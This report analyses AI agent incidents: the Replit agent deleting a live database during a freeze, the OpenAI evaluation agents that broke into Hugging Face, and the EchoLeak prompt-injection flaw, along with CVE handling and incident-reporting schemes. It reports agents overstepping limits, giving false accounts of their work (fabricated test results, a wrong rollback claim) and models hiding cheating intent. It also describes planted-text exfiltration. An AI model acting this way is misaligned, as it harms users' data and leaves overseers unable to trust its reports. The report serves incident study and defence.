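| Identity and permissions | The agent could change live data | The account behind each command | Little, if the database kept access logs |
| Autonomy | The agent acted without Lemkin's approval | Which actions the design let the agent take alone | Approvals that nobody logged |
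| Memory | A project file contained the freeze | Earlier versions of the file and each time the agent read it | Versions that someone overwrote |
| Other agents | Nothing | Whether one agent passed work to another, and their messages | Messages that existed only during the run |

The rollback that restored the data may also have destroyed evidence. According to Replit's guide, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including "any database changes and AI conversation context". Replit may have kept another copy on its servers, but a customer in Lemkin's position can't rely on that and would be wise to export the conversation and the damaged database before restoring anything.

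### Rival causes

The agent said in its messages that the database already appeared empty before it ran the command. A failed query may have made the database look empty, and the command may then have destroyed the records. Alternatively, an earlier action by the agent or a platform fault may have already removed them. Masad's statement that the agent deleted the data makes a platform fault unlikely, but the published parts of his reply do not identify the command responsible.

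According to the same messages, Drizzle, the database tool involved, had returned "No changes detected". If that output was accurate, the command may have done nothing.

The report must record the state of the database before, during and after the command, because this establishes whether the command deleted the data. If the database's log showed that it was already empty a minute before the agent ran the command, the agent would have confessed to the wrong action, and blocking that command would not have saved Lemkin's data.

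It is also unclear whether the model had the freeze in its input when it acted. 80 Level shows the agent quoting the line from the project file, but this was afterwards, so it only proves that the agent could read the file then. After more than 100 hours of work, the full history was probably far too long for the model to read at once, and the harness may have dropped or condensed some of it. If the freeze was missing, the harness was at fault, and Replit should make it reinsert such instructions at every step. If the freeze was there, the model either overlooked it or judged that the command didn't count as a change, and a better harness prompt might not help. The complete input at that step would show whether the freeze was there, and the reasoning that followed might explain why the model ran the command.

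The false statement about the rollback also has more than one possible cause. Masad attributed it to missing documentation, which is a contextual factor, and his remedy was to force the agent to search Replit's documentation. But the agent might have had the relevant page and misread it, or presented a guess as a fact. Lemkin said that it "lied", which would require it to have had the right answer when it gave the wrong one. A list of the documents the agent had retrieved and its reasoning before the reply would show which explanation is right. If the log showed that the agent had retrieved the rollback page, adding documentation would not fix the problem.

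The public record already gives other companies enough reason to keep a separate live database that the agent can't write to. This would have protected Lemkin's records whichever of the agent's commands removed them, and SaaStr agrees that it would have prevented the loss. The record is much less useful to a company that runs the same Claude models in its own harness and wants to know whether they will observe a freeze there. That company needs to know whether the model or Replit's harness failed. SaaStr also doubted that Replit's changes would truly enforce a freeze.

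### The Hugging Face intrusion

Outside investigators had much better evidence about an incident a year later. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation exceeded the evaluation's limits and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. This is the OpenAI case that Pustozerova and colleagues mention.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had likely been responsible. OpenAI, METR and Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, published their accounts on 26 August. Fortune covered all three in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026).

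METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), fills in fields that are blank for Replit. It says that there were about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part, and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The evaluation was designed to keep the agents isolated. A report based on the design alone would have described 1,200 separate agents, the error that Pustozerova and colleagues hope to prevent by asking for the agents' arrangement at run time as well as in the design.

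METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face's access logs could have shown which systems the agents reached, but could hardly have shown why without the agents' reasoning and messages. METR's conclusion is still an interpretation, as METR acknowledges by writing "seemed", but other people with the same records could challenge it. Nobody outside Replit has the records to challenge the explanations of Lemkin's loss.

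The comparison has limits. OpenAI ran the evaluation, so the outsiders depended on the records it had kept and chose to share. The case also involved a break-in at another company and drew worldwide attention, whereas most people who lose a small database to an agent will never have three organisations study their logs.

### Cost, personal data and retention

Complete logs can become very large. Many harnesses send the model the whole history of the task at every step. Suppose each step adds *k* words to that history and the task takes *n* steps. A log that stores the full input every time will contain

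*k* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

words, while a log that stores only the additions will contain *k* × *n*. For a task of 200 steps, the full version is about 100 times as long. The short version is sufficient as long as an investigator can rebuild each input from it. To allow that, the log must record every occasion on which the harness shortened or summarised the history, which is the very information missing from the question about Lemkin's freeze. Pustozerova and colleagues treat the efficient collection and storage of such records as an unsolved problem.

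Logs also copy personal data. Lemkin's database held the details of more than a thousand executives, and a full record of the agent's queries might have reproduced many of them. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, but a company can't know in advance which query will matter. Ezell and colleagues propose redacting the version that goes into a report. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for several incidents to share each one. This would protect people's privacy, but a report on Replit that gave only the category "unauthorised deletion" would omit the agent's remark that the database had appeared empty, which is the best clue to a different cause.

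How long these records are kept also matters. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The median delay in Manifold's ledger is 70 days, so an outsider who learned of a failure from the news would often find that a 30-day log had already been deleted.

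Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs for a default period and extend it after an incident. They also recommend keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. Write access to a live database would be a sensible addition to that list.

The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that its articles on logging do not specify entries for tool calls, writes to memory or delegation. A company could therefore comply and still be unable to answer any of the questions about Replit. Six months may also be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually, because the earliest log entries can expire before anybody notices. These duties apply to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for some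 systems and August 2028 for others. They may not cover a general coding tool like Replit's.

### Runs that nobody can repeat

An investigator with good logs may still be unable to reproduce the failure. Ezell and colleagues ask companies to record the model version and settings such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices where the system allows it. They add that a faithful reconstruction may require the original harness and runtime environment, which outsiders usually can't get. Conditions also change after the incident, as websites get new text, databases get new records, and developers withdraw old models.

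An agent is unlikely to repeat a long task exactly, even when everything else is the same. Suppose a rerun has a 98% chance of matching the original at each step, as long as it has matched so far. The chance that it matches for 100 steps is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A rerun may therefore end without a deletion just because it diverged from the original at an earlier step.

A more promising method starts from the saved input just before the harmful step. An investigator could run that step 200 times with the freeze instruction in the input and 200 times without it, using a disposable copy of the database. If the agent issued the command about equally often in both sets, the instruction had little effect. If the command almost disappeared when the instruction was present, the harness had probably left the instruction out in the original run. The test doesn't require reproducing the entire session,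 but it does require the complete input from just before the harmful step, which the public record of the Replit case does not include.

Pustozerova and colleagues mention further difficulties in systems with several agents, where clocks may disagree, messages may arrive late and copies of data may not match. These faults may prevent investigators from establishing even the order of events. Lemkin's uncertain date is a mild version of the same problem.

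### The agent's account of itself

Much of what people believe about the Replit deletion comes from the agent, including the name of the command, the number of records it destroyed and the explanation that it had "panicked". *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes the agent's messages as an apology in its headline.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin asking the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" In its reply, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent says yes and then restates the question almost word for word. Language models often give answers that fit a leading question, so the reply may be true, but it adds little to what Lemkin already believed. He also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, and an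 investigator should give that score no weight.

There was good reason to distrust the agent's account. The agent had already produced false test results, and its statement about the rollback proved wrong as soon as someone checked. Its claim that it "panicked" is even weaker evidence, because people use that word in such confessions and nothing in the record shows what in the model it might correspond to.

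Reasoning that the model wrote before acting is better evidence than an explanation it gave later, because no accusing question had shaped it. But Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. They cite research by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide their intention and sometimes still cheated. Investigators can use this reasoning to form hypotheses, then check them against what the agent did.

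That check requires logs that the agent can't change. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent might alter its own logs, and that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack to leave no trace in it. A database server, a backup service and the company that supplies the model can each keep a separate record. If the agent reports deleting 1,206 records at noon, the database's log should show the same number at the same time. Lemkin had built his app entirely on Replit, including the database, so he had no log of his own to compare. The most likely independent record was any that Anthropic had kept of the model's inputs and outputs, and under its default policy Anthropic would have deleted that by mid-August.

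## Vulnerability identifiers for agents: the EchoLeak case

Lemkin only learned that Replit's agent could destroy live data when he lost his own. Researchers sometimes find a weakness before it causes any loss, and the software industry records many of these finds in the CVE registry. In 2025 Microsoft used the registry to record EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An outsider could plant text that led the assistant to disclose private data.

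### How a weakness gets an identifier

More than 530 organisations can issue CVE identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). Each of these CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) covers a stated range of products or research, and no central office examines every report. Many are software makers that issue identifiers for their own products, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak.

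The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first decision to the CNA whose scope fits best, which is often the supplier. If the weakness is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA issue the identifier. A supplier can therefore delay but not block an identifier for a public weakness. If the weakness is still private and the supplier decides that no vulnerability exists, the finder must go through a dispute procedure. If the supplier accepts that the vulnerability exists but chooses not to issue an identifier, another CNA can issue one without a dispute.

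The rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (by reading data, changing data or stopping people from using the product). Behaviour with no effect on security should not qualify, so an agent that invents sales figures would normally get no identifier, however often it does so. CNAs should also not assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available, which excludes many agents that companies build for their own staff.

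The Replit deletion is harder to classify as a vulnerability. Nobody appears to have attacked Lemkin, but under the rules, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, including defaults with surprising or poorly documented effects on security. A CNA could arguably apply this to a platform that let its agent write to live data by default.

CNAs count two vulnerabilities as separate if a supplier could fix one without fixing the other. Products that share the vulnerable code get one identifier. If they don't share it, or the CNA can't tell whether they do, each product should get its own.

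A published record must contain:

- at least one product, marked as affected or possibly affected;
- the type or cause of the weakness, unless the CNA can't yet determine it;
- a description in English;
- a link to at least one public source other than the record itself;
- a tag, if every listed product exists only as a service on the supplier's servers.

The rules recommend listing the versions that contain the fix, but they don't require it. They also don't require a severity score or any indication of how often an attack succeeds.

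### EchoLeak from report to fix

Aim Labs, a security research group, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Microsoft reserved an identifier on 9 April, fixed the weakness on its own servers, and published the record on 11 June. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the fix to May and adds that customers didn't need to do anything and that there was no evidence of real attacks.

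The EchoLeak entry in GCVE (2025), a public database that republishes CVE records, contains little detail. It describes the weakness in one sentence, as "Ai command injection" that could let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The entry does not mention planted text, the model inside Copilot, the data Copilot could reach or the change Microsoft made. It links to Microsoft's advisory and a page by Aim Labs, so readers who want to understand the weakness depend on those pages staying online.

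Microsoft entered a hyphen in the field for the affected version. This is understandable because Microsoft updates the service continuously, but the rules also allow dates, and Microsoft didn't state when the service was exposed. A customer who wants to check old logs for signs of an attack therefore can't tell from the record which months to search.

The missing details also cause contradictions in databases that reuse the record. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) displays the message "No vendor fix or workaround currently provided", but the severity rating on the same page includes the code "RL:O", which means an official fix exists. The message probably appears because Microsoft's record has no separate entry describing a solution.

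Automated risk estimates can mislead in a similar way. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Its estimate for EchoLeak rose from about 0.1% in July 2025 to about 7% in November 2026, higher than for roughly 94% of scored vulnerabilities. Microsoft had fixed the weakness 18 months before that November estimate. A company that sorted its work by this number would put EchoLeak near the top of its list, even though there is no patch for the company to install.

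Despite these gaps, EchoLeak suited the registry well because it affected a named product from one supplier. Microsoft controlled the harness and the servers, so it could protect every customer with one change.

A CVE record is more useful for software that customers install themselves. GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, published a record for a prompt-injection weakness in October 2026. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces the record's advice to upgrade to version 19.2.8, 19.3.5, 19.4.2 or above. An administrator can compare those numbers with the installed version and quickly see whether it needs upgrading.

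### Severity scores and weakness classes

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts judgements about a weakness into a number from 0 to 10. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 ("critical"), while NIST scored it 7.5 ("high").

Microsoft and NIST agreed that an attacker could exploit the weakness over a network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by the user, so both gave it an exploitability score of 3.9. They also agreed that the loss of confidentiality could be high. However, Microsoft thought that an attacker could also alter some data, and that the damage could spread beyond the part of the system containing the weakness. NIST accepted neither point, so its impact score was 3.6, compared with Microsoft's 4.7.

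When damage stays within the vulnerable part, CVSS version 3.1 adds the two scores:

3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

When damage can spread, it multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up to one decimal place:

1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3

If NIST had accepted that the damage could spread beyond Copilot but not that an attacker could alter data, the score would have been 8.6. Most of the gap therefore comes from a disagreement about what counts as part of Copilot. This is hard to decide for an assistant designed to read across a company's mail and documents, and the same problem will arise for most agents with access to several systems.

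CVSS 3.1 also has no metric for an attack's success rate. The scorer can only rate the attack's complexity as low or high. Two agents could get the same score even if one followed planted instructions every time and the other followed them once in a thousand runs.

The registry uses a separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), to group vulnerabilities by type. Microsoft first put EchoLeak under CWE-77, command injection. In February 2026 it switched to CWE-74, a broader class for injection of any kind. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still shows CWE-77.

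Neither class is CWE-1427, which was designed for software that fails to separate instructions from other text in a language model's prompt. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) lists it as introduced in version 4.16, which came out before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak. CIRCL also records that GitLab used CWE-1427 for an earlier weakness that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. Someone who searches the registry for CWE-1427 to see how planted text has misled other products will find GitLab's case but miss EchoLeak. For a company trying to learn from others' failures, this is a bigger problem than the disagreement over the score.

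### A tendency that many products share

Suppose that a language model obeys instructions planted in calendar invitations in 2% of runs, and that forty companies have built assistants on it, each with its own harness. The model's developer can retrain it, but can't promise that the next version won't do the same. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that when a model uses access it shouldn't have reached, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier ...".

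Under the CVE rules, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should issue an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and if they are still unsure after a reasonable effort, they should lean towards issuing one. The rules do require a product, however, and it's unclear from them which product that should be in this case.

Under one rule, products that share vulnerable code get a single identifier, so all forty assistants should share one if the model counts as shared code. Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use a different product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each assistant that uses it insecurely needs its own identifier; otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. Under this rule, the answer depends on whether a harness could make the model safe, for example by blocking outgoing messages until the user approves them. If the CNA doesn't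 know, it should issue separate identifiers, so the forty companies could end up with forty records of the same tendency.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the identifier should nearly always be assigned to the application. It compares the application to a website that passes a visitor's text straight to a database. An attacker can use this to extract data, but the database is working as designed, and the website's developer has to fix the fault. Similarly, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is behaving as models normally do. NVIDIA asks whether an identifier would help users find and fix a problem in a particular model, or merely restate that all models are vulnerable to certain kinds of attack. It makes one exception, for models whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned, because the resulting model file contains a specific,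 reproducible fault.

NVIDIA asks a good question but answers it too generally. If one version of a model obeys the planted invitation in 2% of runs and the next version does so in 0.01%, the tendency isn't a fixed property of all models. The forty companies would want to know which version they have, just as GitLab's administrators do. A model-level record would be useful whenever versions differ this much and customers can choose between them, but it would add little if every available model failed at about the same rate.

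The CVE Program has moved slowly towards NVIDIA's view. It formed a working group on AI in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. The group asked its members which AI cases they would give an identifier, and the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" in January 2025. By October the group had a draft guide for companies that release AI products. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), the group thought most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Board members still wanted clearer criteria for assigning identifiers.

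The current rules, which took effect in August 2026, contain no separate test for AI, and a CNA may not use the type of technology as its only reason for issuing or refusing an identifier. Another rule bears on jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Bypassing a detection method that everyone knows to be imperfect should not count as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. Zafran reports that the working group made a similar distinction, under which prompt injections that merely evade a filter would generally get no identifier, while those that expose personal data or produce another familiar security weakness could get one. EchoLeak is in the eligible group.

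Much of the CVE Program's recent attention has gone to weaknesses that AI tools find in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on the subject in July 2026, which reached no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes (CVE Program, 2026). In its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, the CVE Program likewise treats AI companies as finders of bugs. It asks them for reproducible evidence, human checks and ranges of affected versions, all of which a finder would struggle to supply for a tendency in a hosted model.

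The large developers can now issue identifiers themselves. OpenAI (2025) issues them for its own products and services when outsiders report technical weaknesses that could compromise its systems, software or data. Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. The people who know the models best therefore decide first whether a weakness gets an identifier, but they also have the most to lose from a public record of a weakness they can't fully remove.

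### How many runs confirm a flaw or a fix

The developer in the example has to establish that the calendar failure is real, and later that a fix has worked. If the failure has probability *p* on each independent run, the formula used earlier gives the number of runs, *n*, needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 2%, the result is 148.3, and the developer needs 149 runs.

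Suppose the developer changes the model and then completes 300 runs without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the new failure rate is the value of *p* at which 300 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 1%.

For large *n*, this bound is approximately 3/*n*. The test rules out the old rate of 2%, but it can't distinguish a perfect fix from one that leaves a failure in every 150 runs. If the forty assistants together read 100,000 planted invitations a day, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

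Confirming a partial fix takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need roughly 2,300 runs on each version.

If each malicious invitation has an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker who sends 50 has a 64% chance that at least one will work. A failure rate that looks tolerable in ordinary use may therefore be dangerous when an attacker can freely keep trying.

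All these figures assume independent runs, and tests of agents often break that assumption. Suppose the 300 clean runs consist of 30 different invitations with ten runs each. If the results for the same invitation have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs contain about as much information as

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent runs. The upper bound then rises from 1% to about 5%. In the extreme case, a developer who runs one invitation 300 times with the model's random choices fixed may have done one test.

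The bound also applies only to the kind of text the developer tried. Attackers will look for new wording, and a model that has learned to ignore one planted sentence may still obey a paraphrase. If a fix is incomplete, the CVE rules allow a CNA to assign a new identifier to the remaining vulnerability or keep the old one.

A useful record of an occasional failure should therefore contain:

- the number of runs and the number of failures;
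- how many different inputs the tester used, with the inputs or a description of how to generate them;
- the exact model version and its settings, including anything that controls randomness;
- the harness version, the tools available and any approval step;
- the rule for deciding that a run had failed, and who or what applied it;
- the date, because a supplier may change a hosted system without changing its name.

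For example, six failures in 300 independent runs give an estimated rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. A second company that saw one failure in 100 runs could tell that its result was compatible with the first. If the original record said only that the agent "sometimes" obeyed planted text, the second company would have no rate to compare with its own. A CNA can put this information in the CVE description, but no rule requires it.

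### Whether another agent has the same weakness

Willison warns that an agent is at risk when it combines access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a way to send data out. By June 2025 he had already seen attacks that exploited this combination in a dozen products. Checking for it is a practical way to start looking for EchoLeak's weakness in other agents.

A company can check its own agent for these three conditions without knowing anything about Microsoft's code. The hospital's scheduling agent reads messages from patients and has access to their records. If it can also send emails or open web addresses, it may have the same weakness, even if it uses a different model. The hospital would then have to test the agent, because its harness might separate messages from instructions more effectively or require a person to approve each email. The hospital can measure how serious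 the problem is by repeating the test and counting the failures.

The registry doesn't make this comparison easy. Pustozerova and colleagues list three further CVEs for AI agents and assistants: ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Reprompt, and one in GitHub Copilot. The researchers also distinguish weaknesses involving an agent's data, its context and the tools it can use. The EchoLeak record doesn't link to similar cases, so its readers would learn none of this. At the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE information should show how weaknesses combine, because a single entry may not explain a whole attack.

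Suppliers can already state that a product is safe from a particular weakness. GCVE's page on EchoLeak includes a notice from Red Hat, a software company, that marks one entry as "known not affected". A supplier of ordinary software can often justify this by showing that the vulnerable code is absent. Such a notice would mean much less for an agent unless it gave the number of test runs, because ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

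### Other ways to register flaws

Several groups have proposed records that don't depend on finding a vulnerable product. Cattell and Ghosh proposed coordinated flaw disclosure in 2024. Under their scheme, a developer publishes what a model is for and what it should do, outsiders report behaviour that falls short of that description, and an independent panel settles disputes. This would cover the agent that invents sales figures if the developer had promised accuracy, but a developer who promised very little would be harder to hold to account.

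*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) instead proposes a standard report for flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a coordination centre that passes each report to every developer the flaw may affect. With such a centre, a single report of the calendar failure could reach all forty companies, and each could test for it.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) separates a general failure from the reports that document examples of it. This structure would suit the calendar case, with one entry for the tendency and a report for each product in which someone had measured it. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. The hospital can learn from it that attackers plant instructions in text, but not whether a given version of an agent follows them. OWASP, a community that publishes guidance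 on software security, has developed a scoring system for agents that adjusts a CVSS score for features such as autonomy and access to tools.

| Scheme | What it records | Who decides what counts |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A weakness in a named product | Usually the supplier, subject to dispute |
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | A failure to behave as the developer promised | The developer, then an independent panel |
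| Flaw reports | Any reproducible flaw, including one that many products share | Each developer that receives the report |
| AVID | A general failure, with reports of examples | The project's editors |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that attackers use | MITRE |
| OWASP's scoring | The severity of a weakness, without registering it | Whoever does the scoring |

According to Pustozerova and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli proposes a minimal set of elements for reporting AI vulnerabilities. A short form would probably attract more reports, but it needs to include at least the number of runs so that others can reproduce an occasional failure. Another 2026 paper, by Bieringer and colleagues, separates security reports from safety reports. Security reports need more information about the attacker because their purpose is to protect the system from outsiders, whereas safety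 reports concern harm that the system does to others. A single form for both would include questions that don't apply to many people. But someone who finds an unexplained failure may not yet know whether there was an attacker, so a shared first page would make sense.

These schemes could work alongside CVE. Microsoft's customers needed a name for the weakness in Copilot, and an AVID entry or a flaw report could have described the general failure for everyone else. But if each scheme uses its own number and nobody links the records, the hospital will have to search every scheme's records.

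### The model as an untrusted component

Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) object to looking for the weakness in the model at all. In Pustozerova and colleagues' summary, they argue that agent security is a systems problem, and that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the important limits elsewhere, as an operating system restricts every program, well behaved or not. On this view, measuring how often a model follows planted text is a distraction. The harness should prevent the agent from sending private data to a stranger even if the model attempts it every time.

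EchoLeak gives this view some support. Microsoft assigned the identifier to Copilot as a whole, and the fix reached customers without anyone having to agree on whether the model or the harness was at fault. Limits in the harness are also easier to test than the model's behaviour. An engineer can examine a rule that blocks unknown addresses and show that it covers every outgoing message, whereas no number of successful tests can show that a model will never fail.

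But the harness can't enforce every limit this way. An email assistant has to send some messages to people outside the company, and a fixed rule can't always distinguish a proper reply from a leak. The product then depends partly on the model's judgement, so its buyer has good reason to ask how often that judgement fails. In other fields, engineers publish failure rates for unreliable parts so that designers know how much protection to add.

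Suppose the model obeys a planted instruction in 2% of runs and the harness misses 1% of forbidden messages. If the two failures are independent, data will leak in 0.02% of runs, or one in 5,000. But an attacker may be able to write an instruction that defeats both, and the rate could then be much higher, so the designer has to test the model and harness together as well as separately.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the customer puts the system together. Microsoft chose and controlled the parts of Copilot that mattered for the fix. By contrast, a hospital that connects a rented model to an open-source harness and its own patient records may be the only organisation with that combination. The model's developer and the harness's maintainers could each correctly say that their part works as documented. Because the complete system was never publicly available, a CNA should not assign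 an identifier to its vulnerability, and the next hospital to build something similar won't find the vulnerability in the registry.

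## A confidential exchange between companies: the SAFE proposal

If a hospital finds that its home-built agent is cancelling appointments on a stranger's instructions, it can't warn other hospitals through the CVE registry. It could add an entry to a public catalogue, but patients and their lawyers could read it too. Another option is a confidential exchange, in which companies would tell a trusted body what went wrong and the body would pass on the lesson without saying whose agent had failed.

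The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed confidential exchange between companies. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026 through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The alliance had launched eight days before the draft was published and six days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

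### What members would report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of incident that members would agree to report. An AI system

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

A misunderstanding would not exempt a company from reporting an incident. "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," according to the draft, and neither does an agent's belief that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's summer break-ins, in which the models had been told they were offline, would therefore be reportable.

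These categories fit the break-ins of 2026 well but other failures less well. None of the three clearly covers the Replit incident, in which the company's agent deleted a database it could already write to. The database belonged to Replit's own customer, and nothing appears to have leaked. The deletion might qualify as a near miss, but that term fits poorly because 1,206 records were lost. EchoLeak would probably fall outside the list too, because Microsoft fixed the weakness before anyone was known to have used it.

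Members would also report certain near misses, which may be the most useful part of the scheme. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that when an agent probes a boundary and fails, it never makes the news, but other companies running similar systems need to know about it. Manifold's ledger leaves out such cases.

Deciding which near misses deserve a report is difficult. Uber has given the alliance a tool that reconstructs what an agent did and why, and SiliconANGLE reports that Uber runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. If a control blocked a forbidden action in one session in a thousand, Uber alone would have 200 near misses a day, or 73,000 a year. That is too many for a committee to review, so SAFE would need a reporting threshold, such as the first time an agent gets past one control and a second control stops it.

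### Evidence and deadlines

Members would have to preserve evidence after an incident. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), an article in a company newsletter, identifies nine categories of this evidence, including prompts, execution traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and human approvals. Much of this material was missing from the public record of the Replit deletion.

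Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. The comparison fits tool calls and approvals well. But a harness doesn't necessarily record what happened on the system the agent reached, and the company under investigation usually controls the recording.

TinyFish argues that the evidence list determines which incidents exist, because institutions cannot see an event that leaves none of the listed evidence. This is overstated, since a victim can notice a break-in without the attacker's logs. The claim is more accurate for near misses, which usually have no victim to report them.

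The deadlines come from Axios, except for the 72-hour limit and the conditions on publication, which Cybersecurity Dive reports.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |
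| 90 days | Provide an update on the remedy |

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in October that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear from a company, while others want to know at once. SAFE would ask for a quick notice first and the analysis later, which is a sensible way to handle this disagreement.

A notification deadline can't help until someone discovers the incident. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the Australian breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that the company had identified the breach in August, 10 to 40 days before it gave notice. Prompt notice would have saved most of that time. The other 44 to 74 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, which it found only in a review of 50 petabytes of data that followed the Hugging Face intrusion.

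The public report also limits how confidential the scheme could be, since companies would publish an account of a break-in after 30 days. For serious incidents, SAFE would therefore mostly offer early analysis, and lasting confidentiality would matter mainly for near misses.

### What SAFE would produce

According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), reviewers would examine the whole system behind an incident, including the model, safeguards, tools, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. They would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls. Where appropriate, SAFE could also publish reusable tests, machine-readable policies, detection rules, reference configurations and guidance on responding to incidents.

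A reusable test would probably help the hospital most. If a retailer reported that its agent had obeyed a planted instruction, SAFE could turn the report into a set of planted messages and a rule for deciding whether an agent has failed. The hospital could adapt the messages to its scheduling agent and measure how often it fails, without knowing which retailer had the problem. A reference configuration would be harder to reuse, because a setting that blocks deletions in one harness may not exist in another.

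### Who would run it, and who is missing

The Linux Foundation says that SAFE should be neutral, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings, and should treat open and proprietary systems equally. Axios reports that government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers".

Some reasons for caution would remain under neutral management. The alliance's members include BlackRock, Capital One and Visa, so a small company that reports a failure might be disclosing it to its investors and customers as well as its rivals. Nvidia, which helped draft the proposal, also has a large stake in the result. In September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, another of the drafters. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said in Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) that the company wanted to get ahead of discussions in Washington about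 new AI laws.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had not joined SAFE by October. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic were responsible for the best-known break-ins of the summer, and as non-members these two companies would not have to file reports. Hugging Face could report as a victim, but it could hardly tell from its own logs why the agents attacked.

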